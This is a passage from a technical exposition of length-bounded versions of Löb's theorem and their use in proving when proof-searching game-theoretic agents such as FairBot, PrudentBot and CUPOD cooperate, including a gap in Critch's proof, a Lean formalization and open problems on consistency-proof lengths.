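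2. For all k, ψ(k) → (□_h(k) ψ(k) → p(k)), which is one half of line 1.
3. For each k, this instance of line 2 has a proof of at most c·log k symbols.
4. Suppose □_h(k) ψ(k). By D2, the sentence □_h(k) ψ(k) → p(k) has a proof of at most 2c·log k + h(k) symbols.
5. By D3, the sentence □_h(k) ψ(k) has a proof of at most e(h(k)) symbols.
6. By D2 again, p(k) has a proof of at most 4c·log k + 2h(k) + e(h(k)) symbols.
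7. For all large enough k, that is at most f(k), so □_h(k) ψ(k) → □_f(k) p(k).
8. For all large enough k, □_h(k) ψ(k) → p(k), from line 7 and the assumption of the theorem.
9. For all large enough k, ψ(k), from lines 1 and 8.
10. Line 9 has a single proof, so each instance ψ(k) has a proof of at most c′·log k symbols for some constant c′. For all large enough k, that is at most h(k), so □_h(k) ψ(k).
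11. For all large enough k, p(k), from lines 8 and 10.

The threshold k̂ is the point from which the comparisons in lines 7 and 10 both hold.

Line 10 is the reason h has to exceed every multiple of log k. The constant c′ depends on the length of the proof of line 9. That proof contains ψ, and ψ contains h, so we have to choose h before we know c′.

### Two bounded FairBots

Let p(k) be the sentence FB_k(FB_k) = C. By the definition of FB_k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. PA can read this off the source code for all k at once:

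⊢ ∀k (□_k p(k) → p(k)).

This is the theorem's assumption with f(k) = k. So PA proves p(k) for all k > k̂, and two copies of FB_k cooperate once k is large enough.

One general proof covers all these length limits. Adapting it to a particular k takes about as many symbols as writing k a fixed number of times, which is far fewer than k symbols when k is large. A complete proof that the agents cooperate therefore fits within the k-symbol limit, even though it is about searches for proofs of up to k symbols.

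FB_k is unexploitable at every budget, for the same reason that FairBot is. Too small a budget can only make FB_k miss a chance to cooperate.

### Agents with different budgets

Two programmers are unlikely to choose the same budget. Suppose one FairBot has a budget of 10,000 symbols and the other has a budget so large that it takes 20,000 binary digits to write down. The second program's source code contains that number, so the statement that the second program cooperates is too long to fit within the first program's budget. The first program therefore defects, even if the second would cooperate with it.

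Critch deals with this by letting the limit on proof length grow with the length of the opponent's source code. Let G be a non-negative increasing function and let |X| be the length of X's source code. An agent A_k is G-fair if PA proves that, for every opponent X, A_k cooperates with X whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(|X|) symbols that X cooperates with A_k.

**Theorem.** If G grows fast enough compared with e, then any two G-fair agents A_m and B_n cooperate with each other, provided m and n are both large enough.

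To see why, let p(m, n) be the sentence that A_m and B_n both cooperate. A proof of p(m, n) gives a proof that B_n cooperates and another that A_m cooperates, each longer by at most a constant factor. If both fit within the agents' budgets, both agents cooperate. So PA proves □_f(m, n) p(m, n) → p(m, n), where f(m, n) is a fixed fraction of the smaller budget. We can then repeat the eleven lines with two variables.

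The proofs have to include both m and n, so their length depends on log m + log n. A_m's budget is m + G(|B_n|). If m is larger, the m term is enough, because m is much greater than any power of log m. If n is larger, the G(|B_n|) term is enough, because |B_n| is at least about log n and G grows fast. The same holds for B_n with the roles reversed.

The definition doesn't restrict how an agent is written or which proofs it looks for first, so agents by different programmers can satisfy it. It also doesn't restrict what an agent does when it finds no proof, so CooperateBot is G-fair for every G, although anyone can exploit it. PrudentBot's bounded version is not G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot even when it has a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. The theorem therefore doesn't give us a bounded version of every result about modal agents. In 2021, five years after Critch's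 preprint, Barasz and colleagues still described the bounded analogues of their results as unproved.

### The gap in the growth condition

Line 7 of the proof compares two functions and concludes that f(k) is larger for all large enough k. Critch's preprint assumes that f does in fact grow this fast. But the argument takes place inside PA, so PA has to prove the comparison. For any one value of k, PA can calculate both sides and compare them, but it may still be unable to prove that f(k) is larger for all large enough k.

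We can build a counterexample from the one that defeated the single budget. Let p(k) be ⊥ for every k, and define f by

- f(k) = k if no proof of up to k symbols ends in a contradiction;
- f(k) = 0 otherwise.

This function is computable. If PA is consistent, the second case never occurs, so f(k) = k for every k, which is the same function as for two FairBots. PA also proves ∀k (□_f(k) ⊥ → ⊥):

1. If no proof of up to k symbols ends in a contradiction, then □_f(k) ⊥ is false.
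2. If there is such a proof, then f(k) = 0. No proof has zero symbols, so □_f(k) ⊥ is false again.

Every condition in the original statement is met, so PA should prove ⊥, but it doesn't if PA is consistent. The argument fails at line 7 because, to prove that f(k) is greater than 0 for all large k, PA would have to prove that no contradiction ever turns up, and so prove its own consistency.

The problem went unnoticed for ten years. In July 2026, Levine was using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to audit a long list of open problems that another AI model had generated. While checking the problem now numbered MAIS-01, Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on 28 July. Levine gives neither the corrected wording nor the details of the gap, but his open problem is to "establish the internal domination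 required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem" for a specific system. "Internal domination" fits line 7, where the theory itself must prove that f dominates the proof length the argument requires. If this is assumed explicitly, all eleven lines of the proof hold.

Stevens (2016) had earlier come close to this criticism in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*. He pointed out that PA has non-standard models, which contain additional "numbers" greater than all the ordinary ones. No first-order theory can rule out such models. He worried that k̂ might be one of the additional numbers, in which case no program with an ordinary budget would reach it.

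This objection fails against the theorem as Critch states it. We work out k̂ from outside PA, using the lengths of actual proofs, so it is an ordinary number. But non-standard models do matter for f. In some, PA appears inconsistent because one of the additional numbers codes a "proof" of a contradiction. In such a model, the f in our counterexample equals k for every ordinary k, then drops to 0 among the additional numbers. PA proves only what holds in all its models, so it can't prove that f keeps growing.

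Two copies of FB_k still cooperate after the correction, as long as PA can prove a suitable bound on e. In this case f(k) = k, so if e has an explicit polynomial bound, PA can prove that k eventually exceeds the total in line 6. The result is less secure for a proof system known only through a list of assumptions, because the system must also be able to prove each assumption about lengths. Critch and colleagues worked with such a list in 2022.

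For G-fair agents with very different budgets, PA must also prove that G grows fast enough. If both agents have the same budget k, they don't need G, because k + G(|X|) is at least k for any G. Levine mentions using "the repaired cooperation argument", which suggests that this part of the paper also needed repair.

### A concrete system, checked in Lean

The safest way to handle assumptions about proof lengths is to prove them for a specific proof system. Duclaux and colleagues did this in two stages. Their workshop paper, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), contains nine programs and machine-checked proofs of how they play against each other. Levine describes the proof calculus behind the paper's version of Critch's theorem as "bespoke". A custom calculus may have convenient rules that PA lacks, so a theorem about it need not hold for PA.

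In their preprint of November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues replace this with a system S based on PA itself:

- The language has 0, 1, addition, multiplication and <, along with two constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect".
- The axioms are those of PA and one more, which states that the two constants are 0 and 1 in one order or the other. S also has this axiom with the two constants exchanged.
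- A proof is a derivation in a standard calculus for first-order logic, and its length is the number of symbols in it.

S does not determine which action is 0, so swapping the constants "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. Duclaux and colleagues use this symmetry to work out the outcome of a match between FairBot and its mirror image, but it does not affect the FairBot calculation. S is sound because all its axioms are true of the natural numbers when "cooperate" stands for 0 and "defect" for 1.

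Duclaux and colleagues prove a bounded version of Löb's theorem for S, replacing one of the efficiency assumptions from 2022 with a polynomial bound. They then derive that two copies of FB_k, which they call DupocBot, cooperate for all sufficiently large k. They also prove, assuming only soundness, that FB_k defects against DefectBot at every budget.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean 4, building on Saitou and Noguchi's library of mathematical logic. In their evaluator, the result of an agent's search depends only on whether a proof of at most k symbols exists. Running the search would take far too long, so they prove in Lean that such a proof does or does not exist.

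Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof step, ensures that each theorem follows from the definitions. The project adds no axioms to Lean's usual three and leaves no proof unfinished. The kernel's check matters because AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, in about two months, and the kernel would reject a proof if their reasoning contained an error.

Lean's kernel can't check whether the definitions mean what we intend. If the definition of length missed some of the symbols in a proof, Lean would still accept correct theorems about the wrong quantity. Readers have to check the definitions themselves, and Duclaux and colleagues make this easier by leaving only ten of their own to check, including the axioms of S, the length of a proof, □_k and the evaluator. The underlying library must also define arithmetic and provability correctly.

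### How large must k be?

None of these results gives a usable number for k̂. The proof shows where the number comes from, and some invented figures give an idea of how it behaves. Suppose that confirming a proof of n symbols takes n² symbols, and that c and c′ are both 1,000. Line 10 requires 1,000·log k ≤ h(k), and line 7 requires 4,000·log k + 2h(k) + h(k)² ≤ k. The threshold then depends heavily on our choice of h:

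| h(k) | Both conditions hold from about |
|---|---|
| (log k)² | k = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits |
| the fourth root of k | k = 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion |
| half the square root of k | k = 2³², about 4.3 billion |

All three choices prove the same theorem, so a large k̂ may reflect a wasteful argument rather than the budget the agents need. Cooperation could start at a still lower budget, because k̂ only marks where this particular proof begins to work. The proof can also be much shorter than the budget. At k = 2³², or about 4.3 billion symbols, log k is only 32, so the proof of ψ(k) in line 10 has at most 32,000 symbols. An agent that tried this kind of proof first could find it quickly, but one that went through all strings in alphabetical order would never reach it in practice.

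*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses Payor's lemma to give an argument with fewer lines, which might lower the threshold. But line count is a poor guide to symbol count, because a single line that confirms another proof may be longer than all the others combined.

Suppose □P → P has a proof of k symbols, where the box has no limit on proof length. MAIS-01, the problem that led to the discovery of the gap, is to find how many symbols the shortest proof of P might then need, in terms of k and the length of P. The original eleven-line proof gives a rough answer. By line 9 we have a proof of ψ whose length, n, is about k plus some multiple of the length of P. Line 10 then has to confirm that proof, which takes e(n) symbols, and everything else adds few symbols by comparison. So if e is polynomial, the total is polynomial too.

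Levine asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system, which would let a programmer calculate a sufficient budget in advance. He also proposes writing a bounded proof search in a weak theory for two given agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this experiment for a family of agents would give a first indication of whether that threshold grows polynomially with the length of the agents' descriptions, which is also an open question.

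## What happens when an agent must reason about a search that fails?

When two bounded FairBots cooperate, both find proofs that confirm their searches succeeded, but a failed search leaves no such evidence. Unbounded agents deal with this by using a stronger theory, as PrudentBot does when it runs its DefectBot test in PA+1. If the search is limited to proofs of at most k symbols, PA can prove that it failed by checking every string up to that length, but this proof is far longer than k symbols. An agent with the same limit needs a shorter proof, which may not exist.

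### A failure that k symbols cannot prove

Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects.

Let φ be the sentence "AntiBot defects against itself". If the search found a proof of φ, AntiBot would cooperate and PA would have proved a false sentence. So if PA is sound, the search fails and AntiBot defects, which makes φ true even though it has no proof of up to k symbols. Since AntiBot defects exactly when its search fails, φ is equivalent to ¬□_k φ, a length-bounded version of the Gödel sentence. Unlike the original, φ is provable in PA, but only by proofs longer than k symbols.

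### How long is a proof of consistency?

Anything follows from a contradiction, so if PA had a proof of ⊥ slightly shorter than k symbols, a k-symbol search for a proof of any short sentence would succeed. A proof that such a search fails can therefore be extended, in a few more lines, to a proof that PA has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols (written ¬□_n ⊥), for some n slightly below k.

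Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews what we know about the length of such proofs. In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that a theory's shortest proof of its own consistency up to n symbols has at least n^ε symbols, for some constant ε > 0. AntiBot's sentence φ illustrates the idea:

1. Suppose φ had a proof of up to k symbols. Confirming that proof would take at most e(k) symbols, so □_k φ would have a proof too.
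2. Since φ implies ¬□_k φ, PA would contain a contradiction. Its proof would have at most q(k) symbols, where q is a polynomial if e is.
3. PA can carry out this argument for all k at once. It therefore has a short proof that ¬□_q(k) ⊥ implies ¬□_k φ, and hence φ.
4. Since φ has no proof of up to k symbols, ¬□_q(k) ⊥ has none much shorter than k.

If q(k) were k³, for example, a proof of ¬□_n ⊥ would need roughly the cube root of n symbols or more.

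Friedman also asked whether a polynomial number of symbols is enough, and Pudlák proved that it is for many theories, including PA. His proof uses the fact that PA can define truth for sentences of limited complexity, though not for all its sentences. A proof of n symbols contains only sentences of limited complexity. PA can therefore show, without checking strings one by one, that every line of the proof is true, so the last line is not ⊥.

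The cost is very different if the theory that proves consistency is stronger or weaker than the theory in question.

| Claim | Proved in | Length of the shortest proof |
|---|---|---|
| PA has no contradiction within n symbols | PA | at least n^ε, at most polynomial in n |
| PA has no contradiction within n symbols | PA+1 | about log n |
| PA+1 has no contradiction within n symbols | PA | at most exponential in n |

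The proofs in the second row are short because PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so the only step needed is to substitute the number n. The bound in the third row comes from checking every string. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), no polynomial-length proofs are expected to exist in this case. Pudlák warns that conjectures like this one would be extremely difficult to prove, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that if such a result held, any proof that someone who accepts only a weaker system could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

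Not every stronger theory should require such long proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA has polynomial-length proofs for PA plus a "slow" consistency statement, which is weaker than the ordinary one.

The first row means that an agent with a large enough polynomial budget can prove that PA has no contradiction within k symbols, while an agent with a budget well below k^ε cannot. The bounds leave open what happens when both budgets are k, and even bounds of n/2 and 2n would not settle it. In some proof systems, the known bounds are almost this close. For theories with finitely many axioms, Pudlák gives a lower bound of about n/(log n)² and an upper bound proportional to n, in a calculus where one can name an object after proving that it exists. This upper bound does not cover PA, which has infinitely many axioms.

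### PrudentBot on a budget

Critch and colleagues asked in 2022 whether PrudentBot has a bounded version. Duclaux and colleagues define one that runs both of its searches in their system S with the same budget k. To cooperate with FB_k, this PrudentBot must prove that FB_k defects against DefectBot. FB_k defects there only because its own k-symbol search fails, so PrudentBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that S is consistent up to about k symbols.

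If no such proof fits within the length limit, this bounded PrudentBot defects against all fourteen programs that Duclaux and colleagues consider, including itself. If the proof does fit, it cooperates with FB_k, itself and two others. The unbounded agent W, which also runs both searches in one theory, defects against every modal agent, because PA cannot prove that a search with no length limit fails.

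A designer can avoid the question in two ways. One is to run the DefectBot test in PA+1, as the original PrudentBot does. The proof then takes about log k symbols, and PA can confirm that it exists. The other is to stay in PA and give the test a larger budget p(k), where p is a polynomial for which Pudlák's upper bound holds. If PA can prove that p(k) symbols are always enough, FB_k can prove that PrudentBot's test succeeds, without writing out the long proof. In both cases, the bounded Löb's theorem implies that, for large enough k, PrudentBot and FB_k cooperate with each other, as do two copies of PrudentBot.

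The larger budget has the same drawback that the stronger theory had for unbounded agents. Suppose PrudentBot meets a FairBot with a budget K much larger than its own. By Friedman's bound, any proof that this FairBot defects against DefectBot has at least about K^ε symbols. If ε were 1/3 and PrudentBot's test had a budget of a million symbols, every FairBot with a budget well above 10¹⁸ would fail the test, and PrudentBot would defect against a partner willing to cooperate.

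### CUPOD

Critch and colleagues call FB_k DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". FairBot's mirror image is CUPOD, "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. CUPOD_k is the version with a budget of k symbols.

Two copies of CUPOD_k defect against each other when k is large, even though CUPOD seems nicer than FB, since by soundness it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. The proof uses the same argument from the bounded Löb's theorem that shows two copies of FB_k cooperate.

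Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC does against itself, and about 95% guessed that its search would fail. They also suggest that institutions should adopt DUPOC-like policies before becoming transparent. Two institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, and transparency could then make them defect.

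### FairBot against CUPOD

As we saw, when proof search is unlimited, FairBot defects against its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates. Let x mean that FairBot cooperates and y that CUPOD cooperates. The equations are x ↔ □y and y ↔ ¬□¬x.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| □y | true | false | false |
| □¬x | true | false | false |
| x | true | false | false |
| y | false | true | true |

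Both searches fail, so each agent takes its default action, and PA cannot prove either result.

With budgets, PA can prove each failure if it has enough symbols, so the table no longer settles the match. Soundness leaves three possibilities:

- FB_k finds its proof, and both cooperate.
- CUPOD_k finds its proof, and both defect.
- Neither finds a proof, so FB_k defects and CUPOD_k cooperates.

Critch and colleagues conjectured the last of these but could not prove it. The conjecture would follow if the two programs made opposite moves, because FB_k never cooperates with a defector and so would have to be the one that defects. The programs are mirror images, but that does not guarantee opposite moves, because exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. A proof about cooperation might fit within k symbols while the corresponding proof about defection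 does not.

Duclaux and colleagues settled the match in November 2026 for their system S, which treats the two actions alike. Their argument exchanges the constants for "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere:

1. As we saw, exchanging the two constants throughout a proof in S gives another proof of the same length. PA's axioms do not contain the constants, and S has the extra axiom about actions in both versions. So a sentence has a proof of up to k symbols exactly when the swapped sentence does.
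2. Exchanging the actions in FB_k's source code, including in the sentence it searches for, gives CUPOD_k. FB_k looks for a proof of "CUPOD_k cooperates with FB_k". The swapped sentence is "FB_k defects against CUPOD_k", which is what CUPOD_k tries to prove.
3. The two searches therefore succeed together or fail together. If both succeeded, CUPOD_k would defect even though FB_k had found a proof that it cooperates. Since S is sound, both fail.

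Step 2 requires care because a sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by a number, and an ordinary numeral contains no action constants to exchange. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build a different name for each program. They start with the smaller of two codes, the program's own and its mirror image's, and add a function that fills in the two actions in the right order. That order depends on the action constants, so exchanging them turns the name of FB_k into the name of CUPOD_k.

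The result holds for every k and needs no estimate of proof lengths, but it depends on the symmetry of S. Suppose another system had an axiom that "cooperate" is 0 and "defect" is 1. Exchanging the constants would make that axiom false, and step 1 would fail. Mutual cooperation or mutual defection would still require one agent to prove, within k symbols, that the other's search fails. Ruling out such a proof would mean answering the same question about short consistency proofs that arises with PrudentBot.

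The argument also needs equal budgets. Suppose FairBot's budget k is exponentially larger than CUPOD's budget m, so large that writing k takes more than m symbols. Then no string of up to m symbols can state that FB_k defects, so CUPOD_m's search fails and it cooperates. FB_k's budget is large enough for a proof that checks every such string and confirms this failure, so FB_k cooperates too. If CUPOD has the exponentially larger budget, the same reasoning shows that both defect. All three outcomes therefore occur for suitable budgets, while GL gives only one.

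### The matches that remain open

The Lean project of Duclaux and colleagues covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with itself. It settles 69 of them. One of the nine open pairs is FB_k against DBot, a program that simulates its opponent's match with DefectBot and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. FB_k defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FB_k. FB_k cooperates with DBot only if it can prove, within k symbols, that its own search against DefectBot fails.

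Duclaux and colleagues trace all nine pairs to the question of whether S can prove in about n symbols that it has no contradiction within n symbols. They show that if an agent finds the proof it needs in one of these matches, then S has a proof of k + O((log k)²) symbols that there is no contradiction within k − O(log k) symbols. (The O terms are small corrections, mostly for writing out k.) If S has no such proof, FB_k defects against DBot. But a short consistency proof would not by itself guarantee that the agent finds its proof in every match. The answer may also depend on the proof system, since a format that doubled the length of proofs could matter.

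Another open pair is CUPOD_k against CIMCIC_k, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Critch and colleagues could exclude only the outcome in which CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show what each of the others requires:

- If CIMCIC finds its proof, both cooperate.
- If CIMCIC finds none but CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
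- If neither finds a proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

Duclaux and colleagues ran their experiments on the assumption that proofs of failure do not fit, then repeated the calculations on the opposite assumption. They simulated populations of eight programs in which higher-scoring programs become more common. Under the first assumption, all 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. Under the second, 959 did, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. The open question therefore made little difference to the overall result, at least for these programs.

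The match between DIMCID_k and FB_k, which Critch and colleagues had listed as open, can be settled without proving that a search fails. DIMCID_k defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when k is large it defects against every program, including CooperateBot, with which Critch and colleagues had stated it cooperates. Let p mean that DIMCID_k defects and q that its opponent does. DIMCID_k searches for a proof of ¬p → q. Any proof of p can be turned into a proof of ¬p → q with a few more symbols, because p makes the conditional true. A short enough proof of p would therefore make DIMCID_k defect, so by the bounded Löb's theorem p has a proof, whatever q is. FB_k cannot prove that DIMCID_k cooperates, because DIMCID_k defects, so FB_k defects too.

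### Which theorems of GL have bounded counterparts?

Critch and colleagues ask for a version of GL that tracks the proof length for every box. They would then like to extend the Haskell checker to report how large a search limit each agent needs. Duclaux and colleagues settle particular matches but do not supply such a logic. An answer to Levine's question about proof lengths in Löb's theorem would show how much proof length one kind of step requires, but not how much is needed to prove that a search fails.

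We can see the difficulty from □¬□p → □q, the theorem of GL that we proved by a failed search for a countermodel. If we give each box a budget, it becomes

□_m ¬□_k p → □_n q.

Let p and q both be ⊥. The right-hand side is false if PA is consistent, so the formula is true exactly when PA has no proof, within m symbols, that it is consistent up to k symbols. By Friedman's bound, no such proof exists when m is well below k^ε, so the formula is true. By Pudlák's bound, one exists when m is a large enough polynomial in k, so the formula is false. The same theorem of GL therefore holds for some budgets and fails for others. A bounded version of GL would need rules that compare budgets, and the tables of levels do not contain this information.

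A failed search does not always cause trouble. For example, FB_k finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so it defects at every budget. The difficulty arises when an agent has to prove that a search fails, which can also happen when one agent runs several searches in order. Critch and colleagues describe such an agent, CDEBot, for a game with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. CDEBot first looks for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroaches if it finds neither. Because it defects only after the first search fails, a proof of mutual defection must show that failure. Critch and colleagues leave open how to build a bounded CDEBot that cooperates with DUPOC and settles for mutual defection with an agent that encroaches unless it finds a proof of defection.
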